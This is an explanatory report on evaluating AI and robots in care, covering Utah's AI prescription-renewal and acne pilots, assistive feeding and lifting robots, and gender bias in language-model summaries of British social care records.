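The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Even if phases one and two passed without any serious harm, the record could not rule out 240 serious harms in the next 100,000 renewals. Only phase two, with 1,000 patients, would test the system acting without prior approval, and counting those patients alone raises the limit to 0.3%, or 300. Several renewals for the same patient also provide less information than the same number of renewals for different patients.

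The rule depends on somebody noticing every harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, but does not require it to contact patients afterwards, which the researchers in Kenya did. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse might never connect the decline with a renewal.

Doctors who review monthly samples in phase three are unlikely to catch a rare mistake quickly. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake and the company handled 1,000 a month, doctors checking 5% to 10% of them would have only about a 5% to 10% chance of seeing such a mistake in any one month. Sampling is much better at revealing common faults. Phase three relies on the system's own escalations and on pharmacists to catch rare mistakes before patients take the drug.

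Ordinary renewals also harm some patients, so a fair test would compare AI renewals with ordinary ones. The pilot has no randomised control group. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. If AI renewals prevented even a small share of these deaths, they could do more good than harm. But the office wrote on its status page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of them belong to later phases.

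### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because somebody has to consider side effects, new interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

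The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the state did not answer the board's objection to renewals without a doctor, which would begin in phase two. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

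In May, the office considered whether the system should have access to patients' health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not a recent blood test or a new diagnosis. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out three options:

| Option | What would happen on a patient's first or second visit |
|---|---|
| A | The system could renew only if it obtained the patient's records or the patient accepted a free video appointment |
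| B | The system would recommend one of these, and record the reason if the patient declined |
| C | Nothing would change |

The office recommended option B, arguing that ordinary renewals are often based on little information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without studying each one, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. This is a fair reason not to compare the system with an ideal doctor. But the office also acknowledged in its memorandum that pharmacists may know their patients, and that past records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

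Two other parts of the argument for option B are weaker. The office feared that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate, but it would exclude only those who refused the free appointment. The office also thought that compulsory records would add little, because the drug list left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before renewals of three drugs on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and for a blood test in patients taking a fourth, the diuretic chlorthalidone.

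These extra rules would make the pilot safer. Patients on the three blood-thinning drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. The office wanted flecainide removed from the list, and Doctronic's contract no longer includes it or butalbital, a headache drug.

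### Outside testing

An outside security team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities, according to the office's status page. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. But a prescription service also attracts people who want drugs they shouldn't have, so the safeguards have to work against them too. A doctor's approval gave some further protection in phase one, but that ends when renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

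By May, the state had begun an independent review of the data that Doctronic's own doctors had supplied. It has also made outside testing part of the wider programme. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that evaluators approved by the office will examine the clinical and technical aspects of new proposals. Outside testing should correct the most obvious weakness of the early results, provided the evaluators can choose the cases they examine and publish what they find.

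### Who answers for a mistake

The agreement suspends certain professional rules. The suspension binds only the state's licensing division, and the agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing Doctronic. Each prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, even when the system acts alone.

It is less clear how much responsibility that doctor bears. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relied on the system and whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A patient could therefore sue the doctor but could not count on the division to take disciplinary action.

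Doctronic's terms of service were another obstacle because they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its current rules forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to have insurance or cover the risk themselves.

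TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University criticised the contract for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned that companies can change a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, including some injectable drugs it left out for safety.

Federal law is a separate problem, because Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised three unanswered questions about Utah's newer acne pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Is the system a medical device? If so, did it need the FDA's permission before the pilot began? Can an AI prescribe or renew a drug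 at all, or must a licensed human do it? The first two questions also apply to Doctronic, and so does the third once its system renews prescriptions without prior approval.

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lowers the company's immediate risk, but it isn't a ruling that the system is lawful, and the agency could later decide to intervene. Naming a doctor on each prescription may help to satisfy the law, though a court might ask what that doctor decided.

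### First prescriptions for acne

Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows an extension of up to 12 months with the office's approval. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah announced three more pilots that month, all of which could eventually work without a human checking each decision. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physiotherapy for women. Neither had begun by 8 October.

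The third company, Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions. Adults in Utah can use its app to get creams and other skin treatments for acne. The system analyzes facial images and answers to set questions, then chooses among treatments that its developers have approved in advance. It cannot prescribe tablets, and it has to stop or escalate if a user is pregnant or has severe acne. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, but a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less damage than one with a blood thinner.

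Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that for the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. The office describes less frequent reviews: weekly in the second stage, and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. It also requires that, before the second stage begins, the system has reached at least 95% agreement with doctors and has never ignored a mandatory stop.

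Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. One hundred patients are too few to confirm that rate precisely. If doctors agreed with the system in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be between about 89% and 98%.

The acne pilot has one safeguard that Doctronic's original agreement lacked. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription until further notice. Outside auditors will also examine the system's decision logs, with patients' identities removed.

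## Robots that feed, lift and steady people

A robot that holds a fork to someone's mouth, or takes their weight as they get out of the bath, can injure them in less than a second, and the movement cannot be undone. There is more chance to correct a wrong prescription, because a pharmacist can query it or the patient can stop taking the tablets. American researchers have tested feeding robots in people's homes, but a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lifts people and catches them when they fall is still in the laboratory.

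### What changes when the output is a movement

How easily a robot can injure someone depends on whose body it touches. In *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)*, Bolli and Asada describe the design of the MIT robot. Care professionals warned them that old people's skin bruises easily, so even an accidental bump could cause an injury. Bolli and Asada padded the robot's sharp points and covered the places where it could pinch.

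The person can also move after the robot has located their mouth, by coughing, slumping or turning to answer a friend. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating, and one wanted the robot to wait whenever they turned to look at something.

A user who agrees to a meal from a feeding robot must still be able to refuse any forkful at any moment, even with a full mouth. But many people with paralysis operate their devices by voice or with a joystick held in the mouth. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues found that these users could not give commands while talking or chewing. A man who tested the FEAST robot could not check his screen while a tool was at his mouth, so he didn't know which signal the robot was waiting for.

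By default, FEAST accepts silence as consent for some movements but not for others. If the user presses nothing for 10 seconds, it picks up the next bite. Before the fork approaches the face, the user has to confirm and then open their mouth. This distinction is sensible because a loaded fork poses no danger while it is above the plate. But people also open their mouths to talk, and one user replaced the signal with a longer one so that talking would not bring the fork towards him. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes another approach, in which a wearable device helps estimate the right moment for a bite.

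### One bite in six steps

Nanavati's group at the University of Washington built a robot arm that fits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user taps a piece of food on a live picture of the plate, and software outlines it. The arm skewers the food and waits until the user is ready. A camera on the arm then finds the user's face, and the fork moves in a straight line towards the mouth. The user leans in to take the bite, and the arm goes back to the plate.

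| Step | What can go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the bite | The software outlines the wrong food, or the user taps the wrong button | Share of bites outlined correctly at the first attempt |
| Pick it up | The food rolls away or slips off | Acquisition rate: share of attempts that end with food on the fork |
| Wait for the user | The fork sets off while the user is coughing or talking | Number of unwanted approaches |
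| Move to the mouth | The software takes a reflection or a carer's head for the user's face | Closest distance to the eyes, and force of any contact |
| Offer the bite | The fork stops out of reach or presses on the gums | Transfer rate: share of bites that the user can reach and eat |
| Withdraw | The arm leaves before the user has finished | Number of early withdrawals |

Small failure rates add up over a meal. If each of the six steps in a bite worked 98% of the time, all six would work for 0.98⁶, or 89%, of bites. A meal of 30 bites would then have three or four failures. Most earlier studies tested one step at a time in a laboratory, so they could not show this.

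The steps also need different standards. Earlier research suggested that an acquisition rate of 80% is good enough for practical use, which is plausible because a miss only means another attempt. But an 80% success rate would be alarming for keeping a fork away from someone's eyes. Spoons raise other concerns, and those users described to Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) included the amount of food on the spoon and whether it would arrive safely.

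### From a list of hazards to someone's home

Testing a care robot starts with a written list of what could go wrong. Nanavati's group worked with Tyler Schrenk, a paralysed man who helped to design its feeding robot and died a few months before the planned trial in his home. They listed 15 possible failures. Five began with the user, such as taking only part of a bite; five with the robot; and five with the surroundings, such as a failed network. In a full hazard analysis, testers also estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it could do.

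| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which failures to design against | Failures that nobody thought of |
| Computer simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Real lighting, friction and bodies |
| Dummies | The forces in a collision or a fall | Pain, fear and sudden movements |
| Healthy volunteers | Whether the robot works with a living person | Weak muscles, spasms and fragile skin |
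| Intended users in a laboratory | Whether they can control the robot and stop it | Clutter, bad light and busy carers |
| Days or weeks at home | Breakdowns, carers' work and whether people keep using it | Rare injuries |

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that went through most of the later stages. Its lead developer used it on himself for a long period, then nine able-bodied people tried it, then eight people with disabilities, and finally a man with quadriplegia used it at home. A new part needs to be tested in stages too. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), researchers first checked that a new kind of spoon could pick up and release food. Four care home residents then compared it with the ordinary spoon on Obi, a commercial feeding robot.

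Researchers at the University of York have combined simulation with tests in a home-like setting. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes their software, which plans a robot's route through a house while a person is also moving about. It treats the home as a set of places joined by paths. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through. If the paths succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a route is the product of these probabilities:

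P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the direct route to the kitchen has two stretches. The robot has a 0.99 probability of crossing the first safely and a 0.90 probability for the second, where someone is likely to walk, so its chance of completing the route safely is 89%. A detour with three stretches of 0.98 each has a 94% chance, so it is safer, although longer. The software predicts where the person will walk and adjusts its risk estimates for nearby paths. If no route is safe enough, the robot asks the person to move, or stops and waits.

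In the physical tests, a wheeled robot fetched objects during simple meal preparation. Stefanakos writes that it stayed safe even when the person did not move as predicted, because its sensors prevented collisions. He gives no success rates or number of participants, so readers cannot tell how often it got stuck. A probability of success also does not distinguish a robot that waits in the hall for ten minutes from one that knocks somebody over, because both fail to complete the route.

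### Safety standards and limits on force

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. The current edition, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014), requires makers to deal with a list of hazards. Official guidance in BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2* covers robots that fetch things, robots that physically assist people (including feeding robots) and robots that carry people. The standard excludes medical devices, so the use a company declares for its robot can decide which rules apply.

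The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June 2026 and also covers robots for commercial use. An earlier draft, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), had no requirements for transporting people, so it would have been little help with a robot that carries someone from bed to the bathroom.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects more broadly in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision covers risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Without shared limits, two companies could follow the same standard and accept very different forces, and a family choosing between their robots would have no way of knowing. There is still a case for letting makers set the limits, because a push that steadies one person could break another's rib. Factories have more detailed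 rules. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes new requirements for robots that work beside people, but factory workers are mostly healthy adults.

Nanavati's group set its own force limits. The arm stops if the force on the fork passes 1 newton, about the weight of 100 grams, while the fork approaches the face. The limit is about 50 newtons while the fork pushes into food and 4 newtons at other times. All three limits are far below the maximum in standards for robots that work with people.

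A limit on force is incomplete without the size of the contact area. Four newtons on a metal tip of one square millimetre exert a pressure of 4 megapascals, slightly more than the 3.9 megapascals at which bruising typically occurs in non-elderly people, according to Bolli and Asada. The same force spread over a square centimetre of soft silicone exerts only 0.04 megapascals.

Sensors can also fail. The Washington robot runs a separate program that checks the force sensor and emergency stop 60 times a second, and the arm halts if it receives no all-clear for half a second. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second could travel 5 centimetres in that time. As an additional safeguard that needs no software, FEAST's fork holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the user's mouth.

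### The argument that a robot is safe enough

Engineers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a feeding robot, the main claim might be that the fork will not injure the user's face. This depends on narrower claims: that the arm stops at 1 newton, that it also stops if the force sensor fails, and that the user can always halt it. Engineers would test the first with a force gauge, the second by disconnecting the sensor in mid-movement, and the third by checking that users can reach the stop button from a bed and from a wheelchair, including while chewing.

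Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. In the Washington home trial, reflections on the user's forehead made the software detect faces wrongly. A claim that the robot always locates the face correctly would have been false in that home, however well the robot had done in the laboratory. The York group's calculated chance of completing a task could support one claim in a safety case, but it would only be as accurate as the probabilities in the map.

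Like the results of Utah's prescription pilot, a company's safety case is more convincing if outsiders have the time and access to challenge it.

### Six meals on campus and ten at home

Nanavati and colleagues presented two studies in March 2025. In the first, six people with severe movement impairments each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Researchers cut up the food, set up the robot and stepped in when necessary. The last user in the table is Jonathan Ko, a paralysed man who helped develop the robot and co-authored the paper.

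| User | Bites eaten | Typical time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Researchers' interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 15 of 19 | 1 | D |
| 2 | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 24 of 37 | 10 | C |
| 3 | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 31 of 45 | 7 | F |
| 4 | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 30 of 34 | 3 | A+ |
| 5 | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 23 of 29 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 14 of 18 | 2 | A |

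Overall, the robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). Once it had a bite, it stopped where the user could eat it 94% of the time for the first user and 100% of the time for the others. It was slower than people without disabilities, who take 18 to 30 seconds a bite.

An intervention rate measures how often someone other than the user has to help. Researchers intervened 24 times in about five hours of eating, or about once every 12 minutes, for reasons that included moving the plate and restarting software. Users solved another 47 problems themselves. The intervention rate matters more to a carer than the pick-up rate, because a carer who has to come back every 12 minutes can't do much else.

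The user who gave the lowest grade can sometimes feed himself with his own technique, which already does much of what the robot does. He thought the robot could help people who do not have that option. A robot's value therefore depends partly on what the person would do without it, which an average over six users does not show.

For the second study, Ko ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) quotes Nanavati on the reason for testing outside the laboratory. Researchers who want to test one component in a laboratory have to control everything else about the meal, so they miss the variety of real meals.

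Ko's home was a harder setting for the robot than the campus. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others, with a laptop and a mouth joystick in the way of the arm. Lamps and windows confused the face detection, and a carer once put a cap on his head to stop the reflections. In poor light he did not want the robot to approach his face by itself. He found a starting position from which a single rotation would bring the fork to his mouth, so he could control the whole approach with one button.

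In four of the ten meals, the robot on its own delivered fewer than 80% of the bites to Ko's mouth, a step at which it had almost never failed on campus. Ko still fed himself at every meal because he could take over when the automatic movements failed. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from complete dependence on a carer to needing someone on standby. This is a real gain in independence, though researchers were present throughout and did the preparation.

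### A robot that takes instructions

Jenamani and colleagues' robot, FEAST, can also hold a drink and wipe the user's mouth. Users change its behaviour by giving it instructions in ordinary language. One asked it to dip a strawberry deeper into the whipped cream, and another told it to be quiet. OpenAI's GPT-4o translates each request into changes to the robot's program.

Language models make mistakes, so the designers limited what this one can change. It can add only three kinds of step (pause, wait for a gesture, or retract) and choose settings only within fixed ranges. When a user asked to end sips with a button, the model wrongly applied the change to the fork and the wiping tool as well. The mistake was a nuisance that took the user several attempts to correct. Without the limits, a misunderstanding about speed could have been dangerous.

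In January 2025, two people each ate three meals at home using FEAST: one meal alone, one in front of the television and one in company. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%) and delivered it in 70 of 76 (92%). In some failed deliveries, the robot did not detect the failure and returned to the plate with food still on the fork. Researchers had to intervene 18 times.

Only two of the 18 interventions involved the robot's feeding skills. Seven involved hardware, mostly a damaged marker on the mug handle, and eight involved the web interface, nearly always because of a network fault. A test of the arm's movements alone would have missed most of the times somebody had to help.

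Both users had worked on the design since 2022 and are co-authors of the paper. They knew the robot far better than a new customer would, and they had reasons to want it to succeed. An occupational therapist who had not helped develop the robot also tested it in ten scenarios, with two interventions, and preferred the personalised settings every time.

Price is another obstacle. The arms in these studies cost about $50,000. Obi costs $8,625, but it repeats fixed movements and cannot see the food. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as the remaining barriers to feeding robots.

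### Lifting people and catching falls

MIT's E-BAR has a heavy wheeled base that stays behind the user and two padded arms that reach around them in a U shape. The user can lean on the arms while walking, and the robot can raise the arms to lift the user from a chair or the floor. If the user falls, four airbags on the arms inflate and grip them around the hips. The robot has no harness, because old people overwhelmingly dislike wearing one.

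Bolli and Asada consulted three carers and four elderly people, then tried the robot in six situations. According to MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand*, an older volunteer bent to the floor and reached for a shelf with the robot's support, and it lifted the volunteer over the edge of a bathtub. The elderly users had no bruises or other injuries. Ethics rules restricted the riskier tasks, so another adult took the elderly users' place. This was the right precaution, but the most dangerous functions remain untested on the people who would need them.

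One adult rated the difficulty of the tasks at an average of 3.17 out of 5 without the robot and 1.83 with it. These averages are consistent with one rating for each of six tasks, totaling 19 points without the robot and 11 with it. The ratings are encouraging, but they are little evidence of anything beyond one person's opinion.

The airbags show how a design can have a large margin against one harm and none against another. Bolli and Asada calculate the upward force that two airbags can exert on a person as:

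holding force = 2 × A × P × μ

Here A is the contact area on each side (0.011 square metres), P is the air pressure (70,000 pascals) and μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and clothes (0.51). The result is 785 newtons, almost exactly the weight of an 80-kilogram person. The pressure is about one-fiftieth of what would cause bruising, but at the minimum contact area there is no safety margin against slipping. In the tests, the airbags leaked, the pressure fell, and the user slid down onto the arms. Stopping someone who is already falling would take more force than holding them still.

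Timing is the other difficulty. On average, 0.69 seconds pass between losing balance and starting to drop, and software can reliably predict a fall about 0.25 seconds before the drop. The airbags can inflate in that time, but E-BAR doesn't yet predict falls, and the user triggers the airbags with a joystick. The test shows that the airbags can stabilise someone, but it doesn't show whether the robot would react to an unexpected fall. Once the robot detects falls automatically, researchers will also have to count false alarms, because airbags that grab a person who was only bending down could cause a fall.

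### What a 4% failure rate would mean

Robots have become much better at handling objects. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Neither test involved touching a frail person, who could be seriously hurt if dropped.

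Suppose a care robot moved someone between bed, chair and toilet ten times a day with the same 96% success rate. It would fail 0.4 times a day on average, or 146 times a year. The chance of a day without a failure would be 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, so at least one transfer would fail on about one day in three.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure is. If the robot stops before lifting and calls a carer, 146 failures a year are an annoyance. If it drops the person, one is too many. Testers therefore need to grade failures by harm, perhaps on a scale like this:

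| Grade | Feeding | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The fork misses the food | The robot refuses to start |
| Distress or indignity | Food lands on the user's clothes in front of guests | The user waits on the toilet for help |
| Minor injury | The fork scratches the gums | An arm bruises the skin |
| Serious injury | The user chokes, or the fork hits an eye | The user falls and breaks a hip |

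A robot with a higher success rate can be more dangerous. Suppose two robots each perform ten transfers a day. One fails in 4% of transfers, but always by not starting, so over a year it would fail 146 times without hurting anyone. The other fails in only 2% of transfers, but drops the person in one failure out of a hundred. Over a year, it would fail 73 times and have about an even chance of dropping the person at least once.

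The feeding studies sort failures differently. Nanavati and colleagues separate physical interventions from software ones, and Jenamani and colleagues sort them by the part of the system that needed attention. Both methods help engineers fix the robot. A family would also want to know how many of the six failed deliveries in FEAST's home trial frightened or hurt the user.

Serious injuries should be too rare for an ordinary trial to measure their rate. By the rule of three, a claim of fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 transfers needs 300,000 transfers without one. A care home with 30 residents who each needed ten transfers a day would take nearly three years to reach that number. Until then, confidence has to come mainly from force measurements, tests with dummies and safeguards that work even when the software fails, so safety cases matter more here than for a chatbot.

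### Dignity, control and carers' work

Many users want a feeding robot mainly so they can eat without feeling like a burden. For a long time, Schrenk let only his mother feed him, and he sometimes chose not to eat rather than accept anyone else's help. A test that counts only bites and injuries would not show whether a robot makes users feel like less of a burden.

Researchers can measure control by asking users precise questions. The Washington users rated their carers and the robot on whether they got the next bite when they wanted it, whether they chose the food and whether they felt independent. The robot scored better on all three. Both FEAST users also reported more control and independence than with their professional carers. To check that this control did not require exhausting concentration, both teams used a standard questionnaire that scores mental workload from 0 to 100, with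 37 being typical. Five of the six Washington users scored below 37, and the two FEAST users averaged 22 and 7.

Goals that the user sets beforehand are another good measure. Ko set five. He managed to eat while watching television, to have dinner with a carer, and to feed himself while a carer did the laundry. He could not work while eating, because he had to watch the robot and could not dictate while chewing. Meals took longer, but he found it "weirdly empowering" to decide for himself how to eat.

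Dignity is hard to measure with a questionnaire, but testers can count some threats to it, such as spilled food, interrupted conversations and times when a stranger has to help. They should also interview people who stopped using the robot.

Neither feeding study shows whether a robot saves carers time. Researchers did the setup. A fair count would include the time spent on preparation, cleaning and repairs as well as the time carers save by not feeding someone by hand. Ko's carers worried about having to choose food that the robot could pick up, and said that on busy mornings it was quicker to feed him themselves.

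A robot meant to work alone can still depend on carers. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a one-week home trial of a robot that leads mental exercises for people with dementia. Participants missed ten sessions on days when carers were unavailable, and one participant whose children rarely visited completed none. Carers often answered for the person, and their presence could persuade a hesitant user to take part. Counting completed sessions as successes would therefore not show whether the person had wanted to do the exercises.

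Longer trials would answer some of these questions. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams record every network failure and missed docking, record how long each recovery takes, and run trials long enough to separate lasting value from novelty. It also describes long deployments as an opportunity for randomised trials.

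Most studies with older people are still small. Cui, Li and colleagues, in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025. Of these, 49 took place in real-world settings, which is a strength, but 34 had 25 participants or fewer. They call the results promising but limited by the studies' methods. The review covers human-like robots, including ones that lead conversations or memory training, so it offers little evidence on whether a robot can safely lift someone out of bed.

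Carers will probably decide whether many of these robots stay in use. Ko expected his carers to offer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable.

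## AI summaries of social care records in Britain

Many people in Britain who need a carer to help them eat, wash or get out of bed get that help through their local council. A social worker assesses their needs and records them, and AI now drafts or shortens some of these records. If a summary leaves out a fall, the person may get fewer hours of care without anybody knowing why.

### From a visit to a care package

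A social worker visits, asks about daily life and takes notes. The notes inform an assessment of the person's needs, which determines the support they receive. In England, under the Care Act 2014, an adult has eligible needs if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as keeping clean or using local services, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. Someone who can achieve an outcome alone, but only in significant pain, counts as unable to achieve it.

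Someone can therefore be denied care because a summary emphasises the wrong thing, even though every sentence in it is true. "She dresses herself despite her arthritis" and "She cannot dress without severe pain" could describe the same woman on the same morning, but only the second clearly describes a need under the Act.

Some AI tools record a social worker's visit and draft the note or assessment from the conversation. Others summarise notes already on file, which may go back decades. The social worker who made the visit can correct a misleading draft from memory, but a manager who approves the support or a colleague who takes over the case may have only the text.

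Newcastle City Council states in a public record of its transcription tool, Magic Notes, that staff can edit each draft before copying it into the case system, and that the council doesn't use the output for automated decision-making. A person makes the decision, but bases it partly on facts that the software selected.

### The same notes with the gender changed

The most detailed test of emphasis is Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, from the London School of Economics. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people receiving care in one London borough. He took social workers' short descriptions of each person's needs, kept those of 200 to 500 words, and dropped any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as notes that mentioned a mastectomy.

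A language model then rewrote each note with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith and nothing else changed. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, leaving 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions under six different length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024.

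The test uses a standard called counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if changing only the person's gender leaves the chance of every possible summary the same:

P(summary | this note, about a woman) = P(summary | this note, about a man)

The standard compares probabilities because these models are partly random and can summarise the same note differently each time. A mismatch between one pair of summaries may be chance, but a consistent pattern over thousands of summaries is evidence of bias.

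Rickman first compared sentiment, using two programs that rate how positive a text is. He had rejected a third because it rated identical notes differently depending on the person's gender. Both programs rated Gemma's summaries slightly more positive for women than for men, by 0.007 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a care record, a more positive summary suggests that the person needs less care. But the two programs' ratings were almost unrelated, so his counts of words about health are better evidence.

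| Model | Physical health words, women | Physical health words, men | Mental health words, women | Mental health words, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Only Gemma's summaries showed statistically significant differences between men and women. Its summaries of men contained 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than its summaries of women. The gap is small, at about 4.1 physical health words per summary for men and 3.9 for women.

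Word choice differed more. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 for men, often to say that a woman was coping. In one pair of summaries, the man "is unable to access the community", while the woman "is able to manage her daily activities" despite poor mobility and memory. Using local services is one of the Care Act's ten outcomes, so this difference is directly relevant to whether someone qualifies for care.

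In another pair, the man's summary included that he was treated in hospital after a fall for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications", which was true but much less useful for planning her care.

Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had invented illnesses. He found only 18 cases, in all 29,616 summaries, of a term that was missing from the original note. The differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore came mainly from leaving details out of the women's. A test for false diagnoses alone would have passed nearly all the summaries.

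### Whether anyone received less care

No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study can't show that any woman received less care. Rickman argues that the wording could affect how urgent a case looks and how much support a person gets. He expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some of this, but not all.

The statistical test for the health words probably overstates how certain the result is, because it treats every word as separate evidence even though six summaries of the same note are bound to resemble one another. Reassuringly, Rickman got similar results with about 400 artificial case notes. Gemma again mentioned health more often for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference.

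An average can also hide a serious error in a single record. BART's summary of one woman's record ended with a statement that she made unwise decisions about her care, which was missing from its summary of the matching man's record. Across all its summaries, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. But the statement could influence whoever reads that woman's file.

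The notes came from one borough and were much shorter than a full care record. Both 2024 models were small versions that could run on an ordinary graphics card, and newer or larger ones may behave differently. Results may also vary with the kind of text. Rickman cites one study that also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, but another found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, he says his research found problems with one model but more are coming into use all the time. He has published his code and the artificial notes, so a council or supplier could repeat the test on the model it uses now.

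### What social workers find in the drafts

Transcription tools add another source of error, because the software has to transcribe a conversation before it can summarise it. Imogen Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) reports that 85 councils were using one such tool in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI's effects on society. In February 2026 the institute published a study of these tools covering 17 councils in England and Scotland.

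The researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers who buy or evaluate them and with technical experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar about children's care. One social worker had found a reference to suicidal thoughts in a draft, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. The social worker removed it before the record reached the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names or described children in language that one social worker called "horrific".

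Some drafts stressed the wrong details. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or the family's pets when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child.

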